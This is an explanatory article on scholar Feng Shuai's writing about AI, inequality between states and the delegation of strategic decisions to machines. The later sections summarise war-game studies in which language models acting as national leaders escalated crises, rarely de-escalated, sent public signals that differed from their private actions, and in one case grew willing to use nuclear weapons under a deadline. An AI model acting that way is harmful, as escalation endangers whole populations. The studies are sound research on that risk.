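# Feng Shuai on artificial intelligence, international politics and security governance

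## Who Feng Shuai is and where the work on AI began

Feng Shuai (封帅) is a Chinese scholar of international relations who has written since 2018 about how artificial intelligence changes relations between states. He works at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), which is funded by the Shanghai city government and advises on China's foreign policy. His main arguments are that AI widens inequality between and within countries, that competition pushes states to hand strategic decisions to machines, and that global AI governance lags behind both the technology and the rivalry between the great powers. Global AI governance here means the rules, institutions and agreements by which states and others try to manage AI across borders.

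Most of this work is in Chinese, and some is co-authored. The earliest pieces date from several years before ChatGPT and assume a more limited kind of AI than the one now in use.

### Career and institution

Feng comes from Holingol, in Inner Mongolia, and took his doctorate at East China Normal University in Shanghai, according to his staff profile, SIIS's *Feng Shuai*. He is a senior research fellow, deputy director of the Institute for International Strategic and Security Studies (one of six institutes inside SIIS) and secretary-general of the SIIS centre for the international governance of cyberspace. The senior posts are fairly recent. Feng's *Advances in AI Technology and Evolution of the International System*, an early essay in English, lists him as an assistant fellow. In 2023 he co-wrote an SIIS report with six others, Lu, Tian and colleagues' *International Rules of Artificial Intelligence*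 (2023). He was then assistant director of his institute, and Lu Chuanying, the report's first author, was secretary-general of the cyberspace centre. In April 2026 Feng spoke as deputy director at a forum at Fudan University, according to *Shanghai Forum 2026 Sub-Forum on "Global AI Governance"* (2026), a report by the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG).

He is also a Russia specialist. The profile lists his research interests as AI, Russia and Eurasia, and the security of China's neighbourhood, and he is a part-time researcher at the Russia centre of his old university. That university publishes the journal *Russian Studies* (俄罗斯研究), where he traced the history and ideas of what he calls an "English School" of research on Russia. A later article in the same journal, written with Xue Shikun and Li Miaomiao, covers British research on Russia from 2014 to 2024.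 Both articles examine how other scholars study Russia, and Feng did something similar for AI in 2018. His training is in politics, and he relies on other people's forecasts for technical questions such as how soon more general AI might arrive.

SIIS dates from 1960, and its first president was a vice mayor of Shanghai. It describes itself in its *Introduction* as one of China's earliest government-affiliated think tanks for international studies and as accredited by the foreign ministry. One of Feng's two administrative posts is at SIIS's cyberspace centre, which the institute runs jointly with the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that directs internet policy.

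Xin Hua, a scholar at Shanghai International Studies University, gives the fullest description of the institute's relationship with government. According to Xin (2019), in *Chinese Foreign Policy Think Tanks' Policy Influence*, SIIS answers to both the Shanghai government and the foreign ministry in Beijing. The Shanghai government provides the yearly budget, decides appointments and occasionally gives directions on a particular piece of research, while the foreign ministry issues most of the guidance on what the institute studies. In a case study of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade, Xin found that SIIS had closer links with the central ministries than with policymakers in Shanghai. The institute's annual report for 2016 (SIIS, 2017) also mentions research programmes that ministry-level agencies and the city had assigned to it.

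However, SIIS states in the 2023 report that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the institution's. This notice is standard for think tanks, but it matters here because readers could mistake Feng's articles for statements of Chinese policy. It seems fairer to read them as the work of a scholar inside the foreign-policy system, who is free to build theories and has little reason to disagree with the government. The English essay supports this reading. Its first three parts discuss AI and world politics in general terms and would read much the same if a scholar from another country had written them. Their analysis does not depend on the fourth part, which discusses China's strategic choice, cites Xi Jinping's report to the 2017 Communist Party congress, and counts state planning among the country's advantages.

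### The writings on AI

Feng published three Chinese articles on AI in 2018. The first, which he wrote alone, appeared in *Foreign Affairs Review* (外交评论). Its title translates as "International relations in the age of artificial intelligence", and its subtitle refers to an unequal world. The second, with his SIIS colleague Zhou Yiqi, appeared in *Global Review* (国际展望), which SIIS publishes. It deals with states' strategic behaviour, by which they mean the whole cycle of assessing a situation, deciding, mobilising resources and carrying out a strategy. In it, they claim that rivals will move from using AI as an assistant to letting it select the strategy. The third, with Lu Chuanying, covers national security and appeared in the trade journal *Information Security and Communications Privacy* (信息安全与通信保密).

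In the same year, the National Social Science Fund, the main state source of grants for social research in China, gave Feng grant 18CGJ013 for a project on international relations in the age of AI. The award shows that reviewers thought the topic worth public money at a time when few Chinese scholars of international relations were working on it.

The English essay is the best starting point for readers who don't know Chinese. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a Beijing body for unofficial diplomacy, has put the full text online. The essay is undated, but its most recent figure, the number of internet users in China, is from 2017. That figure and Feng's junior rank at the time suggest that the essay dates from 2018 or soon after. Feng, its sole author, sets out the inequality thesis and much of the argument about strategy.

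The later texts are harder to use as evidence of what Feng himself thinks. The 2023 report has seven authors and does not attribute its chapters to individuals, so no sentence in it is certainly his. SIIS offers the report as a free download in English, and the Chinese original, *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* (2023), is dated October of that year. The April 2026 talk is his own, but Fudan published it as a one-paragraph summary, Feng (2026), *Global AI Governance Is Being Disrupted by Rapid Technological Iteration*. The talk is the most recent statement of his view that governance is falling behind.

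The staff profile also credits him with three academic monographs and dozens of papers. It doesn't give the books' titles or show whether any of them is about AI. The case for taking Feng seriously on AI therefore rests on the articles and the essay.

Zhou and Lu, Feng's two co-authors from 2018, also worked with him on the 2023 report. The AI work seems to be as much the product of a small group of colleagues in one building as of Feng himself, so it matters who signed each text. The pessimism about inequality comes from texts Feng signed alone, while he and Zhou developed the argument about machines selecting strategy together.

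### Chinese research on AI in 2017 and 2018

Feng and Zhou briefly surveyed their own field in the 2018 article. By their account, serious Chinese research on AI and international relations began only in 2017. They could name only a handful of teams, including those of the quantitative methods specialist Pang Xun, Dong Qingling of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai.

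Two participants drew up this list, and they may have missed people or defined "serious" to suit themselves, but the date is believable. Feng's essay dates the start of the current wave of AI to around 2010, so scholars of world politics in China took it up about seven years after it began. The government turned to AI at about the same time. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its two big plans for AI in 2016 and 2017, and the 2017 party congress also took up the subject. Feng and Zhou had no established Chinese literature against which to test their ideas. Their early articles try to lay out the subject and contain many more frameworks than findings.

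The field has since grown more varied, and at least one person on the list, Pang Xun, now a professor at Peking University, has gone in a quite different direction from Feng. Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun (2025), in *人工智能与国际关系学* ("Artificial intelligence and the study of international relations"), argue that AI should make the discipline reconsider its habit of leaving people out. Scholars of international relations have long simplified states into rational calculators without free will, feeling or moral judgement. Tang and Pang write that a machine can imitate intelligent behaviour and kind words but has no inner experience of either, and that this comparison shows how much the rational calculator lacks as a picture of human beings. They want research that starts from individuals, their welfare and their emotions.

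Feng's essay, by contrast, treats rational choice as the standard that human leaders fail to meet because they get tired and emotional, and it presents AI as the decision-maker that comes closest to meeting it. If Tang and Pang are right, that standard is a poor guide to politics, and a machine that meets it might still make bad decisions.

### Narrow AI, general AI and the international system

Feng sorts AI into three stages, and almost everything he wrote in 2018 belongs to the lowest of them.

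Narrow AI (also called weak AI) works only in particular domains. A narrow program may beat any human at Go but be unable to translate a sentence, and developers have to build a separate product for each use. It can improve with practice, but only at its own task. General AI would solve problems across domains at about the human level. Feng adds as markers that it could pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge takes it for a person, and that it could replace people in most routine jobs. Superintelligence would far surpass the cleverest human in every respect, from scientific creativity to social skill. Feng takes this last idea from philosophers, calls it mostly imaginary, and leaves it aside.

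Feng says deep learning is the technology behind narrow AI. A deep-learning program is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by adjustable weights and passes on the result. In training, the program processes many examples in batches. After each batch, it compares its output with the desired answers and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the early layers of an image program tend to pick out simple features such as edges, and the later layers combine these into faces or tanks. Feng describes this as turning "lower dimensional" features into "higher dimensional" ones, which is imprecise, because the features become more abstract from layer to layer while the number of dimensions often falls.

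He draws two conclusions from this. The first is that deep learning works best when the task has a clear goal and there is plenty of data. He thinks military affairs and strategic decision-making meet both conditions, and much of his later argument depends on whether they do. The second is that the designer of a trained model does not know which patterns the model has found. They are stored in millions of weights that nobody can simply read off, so Feng calls the system a black box.

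Feng writes that general AI is "almost unlikely to emerge in the existing theoretical framework", and he cites the US National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, which expected it to take several decades. He concludes that human society will stay in the stage of narrow AI for a long time, and that world politics can be studied on that assumption.

This step does not follow, because a system's opacity does not determine how many things it can do. Large language models are at least as opaque as the networks Feng had in mind, yet a single model can translate, write software and answer questions about law. They fit badly into his scheme, which has no stage for systems that work unevenly across many domains. By 2023 he had co-written a paper with a different view, in which Lu and colleagues wrote that humanity seemed to have reached the threshold of general AI. The 2026 talk refers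 to an era of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

The mistake is more about timing than mechanism. If narrow programs, built one domain at a time, were enough to displace workers and upset the balance between armies, more general ones should do so sooner. But the mistake weakens the idea of a long, fairly stable period of narrow AI in which states would have time to adjust.

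The remaining term, the international system, means the states and other actors in world politics, the distribution of power among them, and the rules they follow. Feng thinks AI affects this system in several ways. The most direct is through its use in international affairs, above all in weapons and in advice to leaders, where it shifts the balance between existing powers. AI also acts more slowly, through the economy. As machines replace labour, the owners of capital and the people who understand the technology gain influence inside each country, and governments have to share power with them. These domestic changes then spread across borders, so that large companies and groups of scientists become international actors in their own right and the rules between states start to change.

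The direct route is the easiest to check, since it only requires establishing whether armies use the technology. The slow route depends on a series of steps, any of which might fail. Workers could find other jobs, or governments could tax and regulate the companies before they gained much power. Feng argues for each step in the essay but doesn't measure any of them, and his inequality thesis starts partway through the series, where the machine changes the bargain between capital and labour.

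## How AI could make the world more unequal

Feng argues in the 29-page article for *Foreign Affairs Review* that AI weakens labour and strengthens whoever owns or understands the machines, first inside each country and then between countries. The steps below come from the English essay, where he makes this case more briefly. He may defend some of them at greater length in the Chinese article.

The essay's position on the publisher's website, shortly after Liu's *Denuclearization Process of Korean Peninsula Started*, an article about the talks with North Korea, suggests that it dates from 2018. BCIS's *CPIFA Foreign Affairs Journal List 2025* (2026), a Sri Lankan study centre's index of the publisher's quarterly, lists Liu's article in issue 128, from 2018. The index has gaps and omits Feng's essay, so the exact issue is uncertain.

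### From the factory to the world order

Feng divides AI's effects into three levels: the sector (mainly weapons and advice to leaders), the institution (the bargain between capital and labour, and with it power inside a country) and the system (the rules between states). Feng's argument that AI could make the world more unequal starts at the institutional level and extends to the system level.

Feng's argument starts from the premise that the AI industry's purpose is to replace people in production with machines. Feng expects this to cause structural unemployment, in which firms produce as much as before but no longer need the workers. An economic recovery therefore doesn't bring the jobs back, as it does when firms have cut output in a recession. Each new field that AI enters adds to the number of unemployed people and keeps them out of work longer.

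Wealth gaps then widen between individuals, industries and countries. The gains from higher productivity go mostly to the owners of capital, and people with low incomes or little schooling lose most. Feng expected a huge gap between AI-related and traditional businesses within five to ten years. The few countries that lead in AI hold a monopoly for some time and make enormous profits from it. Capital and talent move towards them, and developing countries have only a limited time to modernise.

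The next step is from wealth to power. Feng holds that the way a society produces things fundamentally determines how it distributes power, a principle close to Marx's, and he concludes that governments will have to share some of theirs. He pictures the result as a pyramid of political, capital and technological power:

- The state keeps security, taxation and social management, and remains the only body that may lawfully use force.
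- Large multinationals own the data and the algorithms. They take over some of the state's role in finance and information, and supply the public with data and economic information.
- The "scientist community", Feng's name for the small group of top AI researchers who gain political influence from scarce knowledge, sets basic standards and has moral influence.

States, multinationals and scientists also act abroad. States keep competing for power under the existing rules. Multinationals pursue profit, mostly by peaceful means because they cannot lawfully use force, and provide some public services to smaller countries. Scientists form a cross-border group that helps build consensus. Feng expects states and companies to disagree about the limits of company power but to agree fully on breaking the scientists' monopoly on knowledge.

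### Wages and jobs

Feng claims that productivity gains will not lead to general wage growth. This is a strong claim, because average pay stays flat only if labour's share of output falls as fast as output per worker rises. Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output, so if output per worker rises by 2% and labour's share stays the same, average pay also rises by 2%.

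In the United States, labour's share of output has been falling since about 2000. If workers receive about 60% of output and productivity grows by 2% a year, their share would have to fall by more than one percentage point a year to cancel the gain in average pay. The actual decline has been much slower, so labour's share can fall for a long time while average pay still rises. But the average can rise because engineers earn more even as clerks earn less, which would still fit Feng's picture.

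AI probably didn't cause much of the fall so far, because most of it came before anyone used language models. Economists propose earlier automation as one cause, which gives Feng's mechanism some support, but they also propose competition from imports and weaker trade unions.

Programmers took up AI early, and their work shows how jobs can survive it. A model can write code in minutes, but people still have to review the code, test it and decide what is worth releasing. This work becomes more valuable when code is quick to produce, and this is the main way automation creates demand for labour as well as destroying it. Feng leaves this effect out. The permanent unemployment he describes follows only if machines take over the remaining steps too, or if the people who lose their jobs can't learn to do them.

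### Who owns the technology

Feng's argument also depends on a few owners controlling AI, because they can't charge much for something that everyone can get cheaply. The evidence on this since 2018 is mixed. Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University, writes in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological breakthroughs in the age of AI and reflections on risk", 2025) that the quality and low cost of the models released for free by the Hangzhou company DeepSeek cast doubt on both America's technical monopoly and the profits its investors expected. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now come from China and are some months behind the strongest closed models.

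Prices have fallen quickly too, partly because developers compete and partly because small models have caught up with older large ones. A monopoly over any particular level of ability therefore doesn't last long, though the leaders can stay ahead for much longer because they keep improving their models.

Computing capacity is far more concentrated than the models. *经纬度* (2026), a commentary from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, cites World Bank figures on colocation data centres, which rent space to many companies. High-income countries have 77% of the world's colocation capacity, and low-income countries have less than 0.1%. The figures exclude data centres that technology giants build for their own use. A free model has limited value for a country with few machines to run it on. Its firms can rent capacity abroad, but they pay a foreign owner and depend on a foreign government to allow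 the service.

Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen, similarly writes in *Social order in age of artificial intelligence* (2025) that technical capability is highly concentrated and commercial operation highly monopolised, while users are highly dispersed. This is compatible with falling prices, since billions of people could use AI while a few companies own what it runs on. Feng's claim about the power of capital requires only that ownership be concentrated in this way.

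Cheap AI may make things worse for poor countries. Many countries that industrialised late began with work that needed a lot of cheap labour, then used the earnings to move into more advanced industries. A firm has reason to automate a job once the machine costs less than the worker, so as AI gets cheaper, it puts lower-paid workers at risk. Call centres and bookkeeping are the most exposed because language models can already do much of that work. Sewing shirts is safer for now because it needs human hands or expensive robots. Open models give poor countries access to AI but don't protect the advantage they get from low wages.

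### Technology or capitalism

Huang Zhong (2019), in *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* ("Artificial intelligence and international relations in the next ten years"), reaches similar conclusions through more openly Marxist reasoning. Huang, a scholar at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, also assumes narrow AI, so he limits his forecast to a decade. He describes the danger to developing countries more fully than Feng does. Those that depend on labour-intensive industry could face ruin, and countries would no longer be able to grow through cheap labour. Rich countries wouldn't get their old jobs back either, Huang argues, because a government can press a company to bring its factories home but can't stop it from automating them.

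Huang takes his figures on countries from the consultancy PwC, which forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. China would gain $7 trillion and North America $3.7 trillion, together about 68% of the total. Latin America would gain $0.5 trillion, and Africa, Oceania and the less developed parts of Asia would together gain $1.2 trillion. Every region becomes richer in this forecast, but some gain much more than others. He also cites a McKinsey estimate that 49% of paid jobs across 46 countries could be automated to some degree. This is an estimate of what is technically possible, not a forecast of unemployment.

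Huang disagrees with Feng about the cause of this inequality. Feng traces it to AI's effect on labour, while Huang says that AI only appears to be the cause and that the real one is an unjust capitalist system. He argues that the whole of society takes part in production, but private owners keep the proceeds. When they replace workers with machines, they also reduce what workers can spend, and the poor can never buy goods as fast as the rich can produce them. Huang therefore expected a large economic crisis around 2027, in which workers who lost their jobs to the slump would join those who had lost them to machines. He thought financiers would profit from the crisis because AI gives them faster and better tools for speculation.

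The date is the weakest part of Huang's forecast. He gets it by adding about ten years to the recovery of 2017, but the pandemic recession of 2020 broke that cycle. His mechanism also has a gap, because investment can keep demand up when wages don't, as heavy spending on data centres has helped to do in the United States in recent years. Huang might reply that he also warned of too much money chasing AI and feeding a bubble. A boom built on that spending can't show whether he is right until it either pays off or collapses.

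Huang seems closer to the truth about the cause. A machine can make a worker unnecessary, but ownership, taxes and bargaining determine who receives the income it produces. If a country taxed the owners heavily, or gave every citizen shares in the companies, the same technology would have a different effect on inequality. Feng's essay barely considers such choices. But Huang is too confident that China's socialist system will handle unemployment better. He gives no example of it doing so, and American figures on labour's share of income can't show how a different system would cope.

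### The scientist community

Feng's view of scientists is the part of the pyramid that has held up least well. Feng expected top AI researchers to have an independent voice because they were few and irreplaceable. Many of the best-known now work for companies, and frontier research depends on the companies' chips. Some do have moral influence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and people listened. But he had to give up his position at a leading company to do so, which suggests that, contrary to what Feng supposed, influence over the public and control over the technology don't go together.

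Scientists in other fields are becoming dependent as well. In *Knowledge Power in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), Cao Wei of Southeast University in Nanjing studies researchers who use AI as a tool. Cao argues that large cloud platforms constrain how these researchers work, because the systems are opaque and a project built around one company's interface is hard to move. Large technology companies also use their models to turn open knowledge into paid services. Cao concludes that both trends make science less independent. If that is right, power is moving from scientists to companies, even in fields that have little to do with building AI.

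Feng did foresee that states and companies would want to break the scientists' monopoly. The companies have largely done so by hiring them.

### What depends on narrow AI

Feng based all of this on the expectation of a long age of narrow AI, but general-purpose language models have overtaken that expectation. These models are still uneven. They can solve hard mathematics problems but misread a simple picture, and they may answer a question correctly once and then get it wrong on a second try. They also only partly meet Feng's own markers for general AI, since chatbots can pass for human in conversation but have not replaced people in most routine jobs.

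The premise was wrong about what one system can do, and partly right about how slowly work would change. Feng's conclusion about the growing power of capital doesn't depend on it, since a general model needs even more investment than a narrow one. His claim about unemployment is stronger without it. If developers have to build a new product for every field, displaced workers can move to fields that don't have one yet, and general models leave fewer such fields. Dropping the premise weakens his claim about China the most.

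### China's opportunity

Feng writes that AI will give China its first chance to enter an industrial revolution at the technological frontier. He points to private investment, a large pool of talent, state planning, data from more than 750 million internet users, and internet companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu that can hire from all over the world. From these he concludes that China can take "an important position in the new international system".

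Feng's broad prediction was good, as DeepSeek and the other Chinese open-weight models show. His argument from data was weaker. A huge home market is a great advantage when every application learns from records in its own field, such as payments or deliveries. But language models learn first from text of every kind, much of it available to developers anywhere, and the supply of advanced chips matters at least as much as the number of users. Feng didn't discuss chips in this part of the essay, and he didn't foresee that Chinese companies would gain influence by giving their models away.

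In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay translated by the newsletter Sinification, the scholar Di Dongsheng has since urged Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. A second supplier gives a poor country lower prices and some bargaining power. But if the country can't build or run the systems itself, it still depends on one of two large powers, and the gap between countries that Feng described remains.

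His optimism about China also seems inconsistent with the rest of the essay. He counts the internet giants among the country's strengths shortly after warning that such companies will take over powers of the state. He expects AI to cause lasting unemployment wherever industry adopts it, yet he praises the government for speeding up adoption and says nothing about Chinese workers.

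## How competition could hand strategic decisions to machines

Feng's inequality thesis is about the gap between the countries that lead in AI and the rest. His article with Zhou Yiqi, published in *Global Review* (2018, no. 4), is mainly about how the leading countries compete with each other. Its title translates as "Changes in the pattern of state strategic behaviour in the age of artificial intelligence", and its subtitle refers to a competition of data and algorithms. Feng and Zhou assume narrow AI, not a superintelligence that seizes power. In their account, governments let AI choose the strategy because they fear losing to their rivals.

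### From adviser to decision-maker

Feng and Zhou list four steps of strategic behaviour (assessment, decision, mobilisation and execution) and four functions of AI (cognition, prediction, decision and integrated solutions). Cognition, which belongs to assessment, means making sense of raw information, for example by finding a missile launcher in a satellite image. Prediction links assessment to decision, because comparing strategies requires guessing how the rival will respond. The decision function compares the options and picks one. Integrated solutions combine these functions in a single system, which can then also help with mobilisation and execution.

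AI can be used at every step of the decision cycle. Leaders who make only the decision themselves still rely on a machine's description of the situation.

In what Feng and Zhou call the first-mover advantage mode, a few states have such systems and their rivals don't. AI assesses risks and proposes options, and people choose the strategy. In his English essay, Feng attributes the advantage to the system's ability to express risks as probabilities, suggest options outside the usual patterns of human thought, and learn a rival's habits through repeated encounters. He thinks a state without such a system would be at an absolute disadvantage.

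In the data–algorithm competition mode, all the main rivals use AI, and the machine selects the strategy. Success then depends on who has the better data and algorithms.

The first-mover advantage mode does not last because the advantage disappears once rivals have similar systems. The person who chooses is then the slowest part of the process, and removing that person is a way to get ahead again. In the English essay, Feng also expects AI to propose military strategies too complex for people to understand, which suggests another reason machines could end up making the decisions. A commander who can't understand a proposal can either reject it and lose the benefit or approve it on trust, which in effect lets the machine choose.

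### The argument as a game

The central argument has four premises:

1. No state can tolerate strategic defeat.
2. Letting the machine select the strategy makes a state more efficient, and the state that does so keeps the advantage for itself.
3. If people lose control of the machine, every state suffers, so the risk is shared.
4. The weaker side will therefore remove human selection to avoid defeat, and its rivals will follow.

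A game between two states, A and B, illustrates how this works. The game and its numbers don't come from Feng and Zhou. Suppose that when a state removes human choice, it gains 3, its rival loses 3, and the resulting risk lowers each side's result by 1. The table lists A's result first.

| | B keeps human choice | B removes human choice |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human choice | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A removes human choice | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

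If only A removes human choice, it gains 3, loses 1 to the risk, and ends at 2. B loses 3 to its rival and 1 to the risk, so it ends at −4. If both remove human choice, their gains and losses against each other cancel out, but each loses 2 to the risk from both machines and ends at −2.

A's payoff is 2 higher if it removes human choice, whatever B does. If B keeps human choice, A gets 2 instead of 0, and if B removes it, A gets −2 instead of −4. The same is true for B, so both remove it and get −2, although both would get 0 if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

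A state does better by removing human choice only while its private gain is larger than the risk it bears itself. If the risk were 4 instead of 1, a state would lose 1 by removing human choice whatever its rival did, so self-interest would lead both states to keep it. But leaders act on the risk they perceive. If both thought the risk was 1 when it was really 4, they would both remove human choice and end at −8.

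The game treats the two states alike, so it takes the premise about defeat to explain why the weaker one moves first. A state close to defeat might value the gain at 6, and would then accept a risk of 4. Its rival would still lose by following if it valued the gain at only 3, so it would follow only if the first state's move put it in danger of defeat too. The claim that rivals will follow is therefore the hardest step in the argument to justify. A state with a comfortable lead could respond by building more ships and missiles without changing how it makes decisions.

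Besides adding speed, automation may make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control, as Schwartz and Horowitz found in experiments that Payne (2026) cites in *AI Arms and Influence*. An automated system might carry out a threat that a leader could back down from.

### What an agreement would have to verify

A promise to keep human choice doesn't change the payoffs in the table, but inspection can. Suppose that when inspectors catch a cheater in time, the rival removes human choice too, so the cheater gets −2 instead of 2. If the chance of being caught is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 2(1 − p) − 2p, or 2 − 4p, which is below zero when p is more than one half. Each side would therefore have to believe that inspectors would catch most violations, though not all, before the cheater gained anything.

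Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University doubt that inspectors could do this. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of US AI armaments on China–US strategic stability") (2025), they point out that nuclear inspectors can look for physical things such as missile launchers and test sites. Military AI is largely software, which a state can hide in ordinary data centres and update within weeks. Even inspectors with full access might not understand what the training had produced. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says more bluntly that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

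An agreement to keep human choice is less demanding in one respect, because inspectors would need to check only who makes the decision, not how the model behaves. However, a state can keep a person in the process who only approves the model's recommendations. Ding and Jiang cite the Israeli military's use of an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected targets in Gaza. Its operators said they did little more than approve its output. Ding and Jiang also cite a Carnegie Mellon University team that used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds, which would give few people enough time to check a recommendation properly.

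Feng and Zhou describe governments that remove human selection to gain an advantage. Ding and Jiang describe commanders who give it up gradually, because they are short of time and trust the machine too much, while the official rules still require a human decision. Ding and Jiang's account seems more likely, because it doesn't require any government to take a step that would look reckless, and a rival would find the gradual change much harder to notice.

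### Whether machines make better strategists

The argument depends on machines being better at selecting a strategy than people advised by machines. Feng and Zhou acknowledge in a footnote that machines have weaknesses. These deserve more discussion, because the private gain in the game could shrink to nothing if they are serious.

Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University make this objection in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The influence of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance", 2020). They write that AI does well at tasks with clear rules and easily measured outcomes, such as chess. Strategic problems between great powers don't always fit this description. Analysts can't turn everything that matters into data, and an algorithm that looks for correlations is badly suited to questions about causes.

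Part of this account is out of date, because language models can handle many tasks that have no fixed rules. But the point about strategy still holds. A Go program can play millions of games and learn from every result. There are very few nuclear crises to learn from, and when one ends peacefully, nobody can rerun it to find out whether another strategy would have worked better. Feng said that deep learning needs a clear goal and plenty of data, which grand strategy often lacks.

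The case for removing people is much stronger in tactics. Jia and Wang describe a 2020 contest in which an AI system beat a skilled US Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. A dogfight has an obvious winner, and developers can simulate it as often as they like. Jia and Wang think the pilot's decisions are now the slow part of air combat. Armies therefore have good reason to let machines decide in fights that last seconds. Feng and Zhou are right only if the same pressure also reaches the people who decide whether to fight.

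Tang and Pang, who reject the idea that people are rational calculators, object more fundamentally that optimisation isn't the only way people make decisions and may not even be the most important one. In their view, AI might make fewer technical mistakes in routine matters, but nearly all important decisions are moral ones. They write that the world avoided catastrophe in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 partly because individuals at sea and in the air followed their own judgement at critical moments. The best known of these is Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who is said to have opposed firing a nuclear torpedo when others on his submarine wanted to.

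This is a good reason to keep people in charge, but it doesn't refute Feng and Zhou's prediction. Their argument requires only that leaders believe a machine will give them an advantage. If Tang and Pang are right and the leaders are wrong, states will still hand the decision to machines, and the results will be worse than the leaders expect.

### Black-box risk and simulated crises

Feng and Zhou call one of the resulting dangers black-box risk, meaning that people cannot explain, foresee or correct what a machine-learning system does. A system may pursue a goal its users never intended. It may also cross moral limits that a human leader would respect, because its objective does not rule that out.

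Researchers have started to test something close to this by asking language models to run countries in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early test in which five models chose from 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis. All of them escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern.

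Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The two sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents occasionally made an action more aggressive than the one the model had chosen.

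No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under heavy pressure, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but happened. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Conflicts sped up when both sides found each other credible, which counts against the hope that an automatic threat will keep the peace.

Deadlines made a large difference. Against the other models, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of the six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of the eight with a deadline. These are small numbers, but Payne reports that one model seemed passive in open-ended games and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. Feng's essay presents AI as free from impulse and fatigue. The models can't get tired, but a time limit in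 the instructions still changed how they behaved, and the prospect of defeat made at least one more willing to take the kind of risk that Feng and Zhou expected human leaders to take.

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found less use of nuclear weapons. The researchers took 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times, with the answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

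The share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these responses were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its responses, and it was also the model most likely to choose no escalation, at 58%. In many real crises a nuclear threat would be a disaster in itself, but the models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons.

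The models' inconsistency is more worrying, since all five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when the prompt included sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Some of this variation may be sensible, since countries differ. But a model that changes its answer when asked the same question again isn't the neutral calculator Feng described.

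Even the language of the question can affect what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, put nine models in charge of a fictional nuclear-armed country whose rival had no nuclear weapons. Each model chose only the final move, after nine rounds of escalation. Only the language varied. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

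*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with human participants in geopolitical simulations and found that both generally chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Evidence that models escalate therefore does not by itself show that they are more dangerous than people.

These experiments are limited because a government would probably build a specialised system rather than ask a public chatbot whether to start a war. Developers have also replaced many of these models with newer ones. But the results affect the game, because an adviser that gives different answers on different days offers a smaller private gain and carries a larger risk. Leaders who understood this would have less reason to give up human choice. Published tests of this kind could slow the process that Feng and Zhou describe, if governments read them.

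### Weak states and the threshold of war

The other danger the article describes is divide risk, the possibility that AI may make the power gap between a few large states and the rest permanent. A weak state has always been able to hope that a stronger one would blunder, or that it would have the better general. Feng and Zhou fear that AI will take away these hopes, and that weak states with no ordinary way to defend their interests will turn to extreme means.

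The inequality thesis was mainly about poverty and dependence, but under divide risk the gap also endangers strong countries. Divide risk also covers countries that the two-state game leaves out. Even if the great powers agreed that humans would keep making strategic decisions, countries outside the agreement might still feel desperate enough to seek nuclear weapons or sponsor terrorism.

Feng's English essay gives weak states another reason to worry. War is rare partly because it is expensive and because voters and officials dislike casualties. Unmanned weapons make war less expensive. An army has to train every soldier separately, but it can train an algorithm once and copy it to every machine of the same type, so losing some machines matters less. These weapons also lower the political risk, because fewer of the country's own people die. Feng concludes that large countries will show less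 self-restraint and that their arms race will speed up.

Jia and Wang accept the point about copying programs. A fighter pilot takes about five years and between $3 million and $11 million to train, while a trained program needs no such investment for each new aircraft. But they criticize the prediction in Feng's *Foreign Affairs Review* article that intelligent weapons will bring casualties close to zero. They write that it might come true in the long run but lacks a factual basis for now and takes too simple a view of war.

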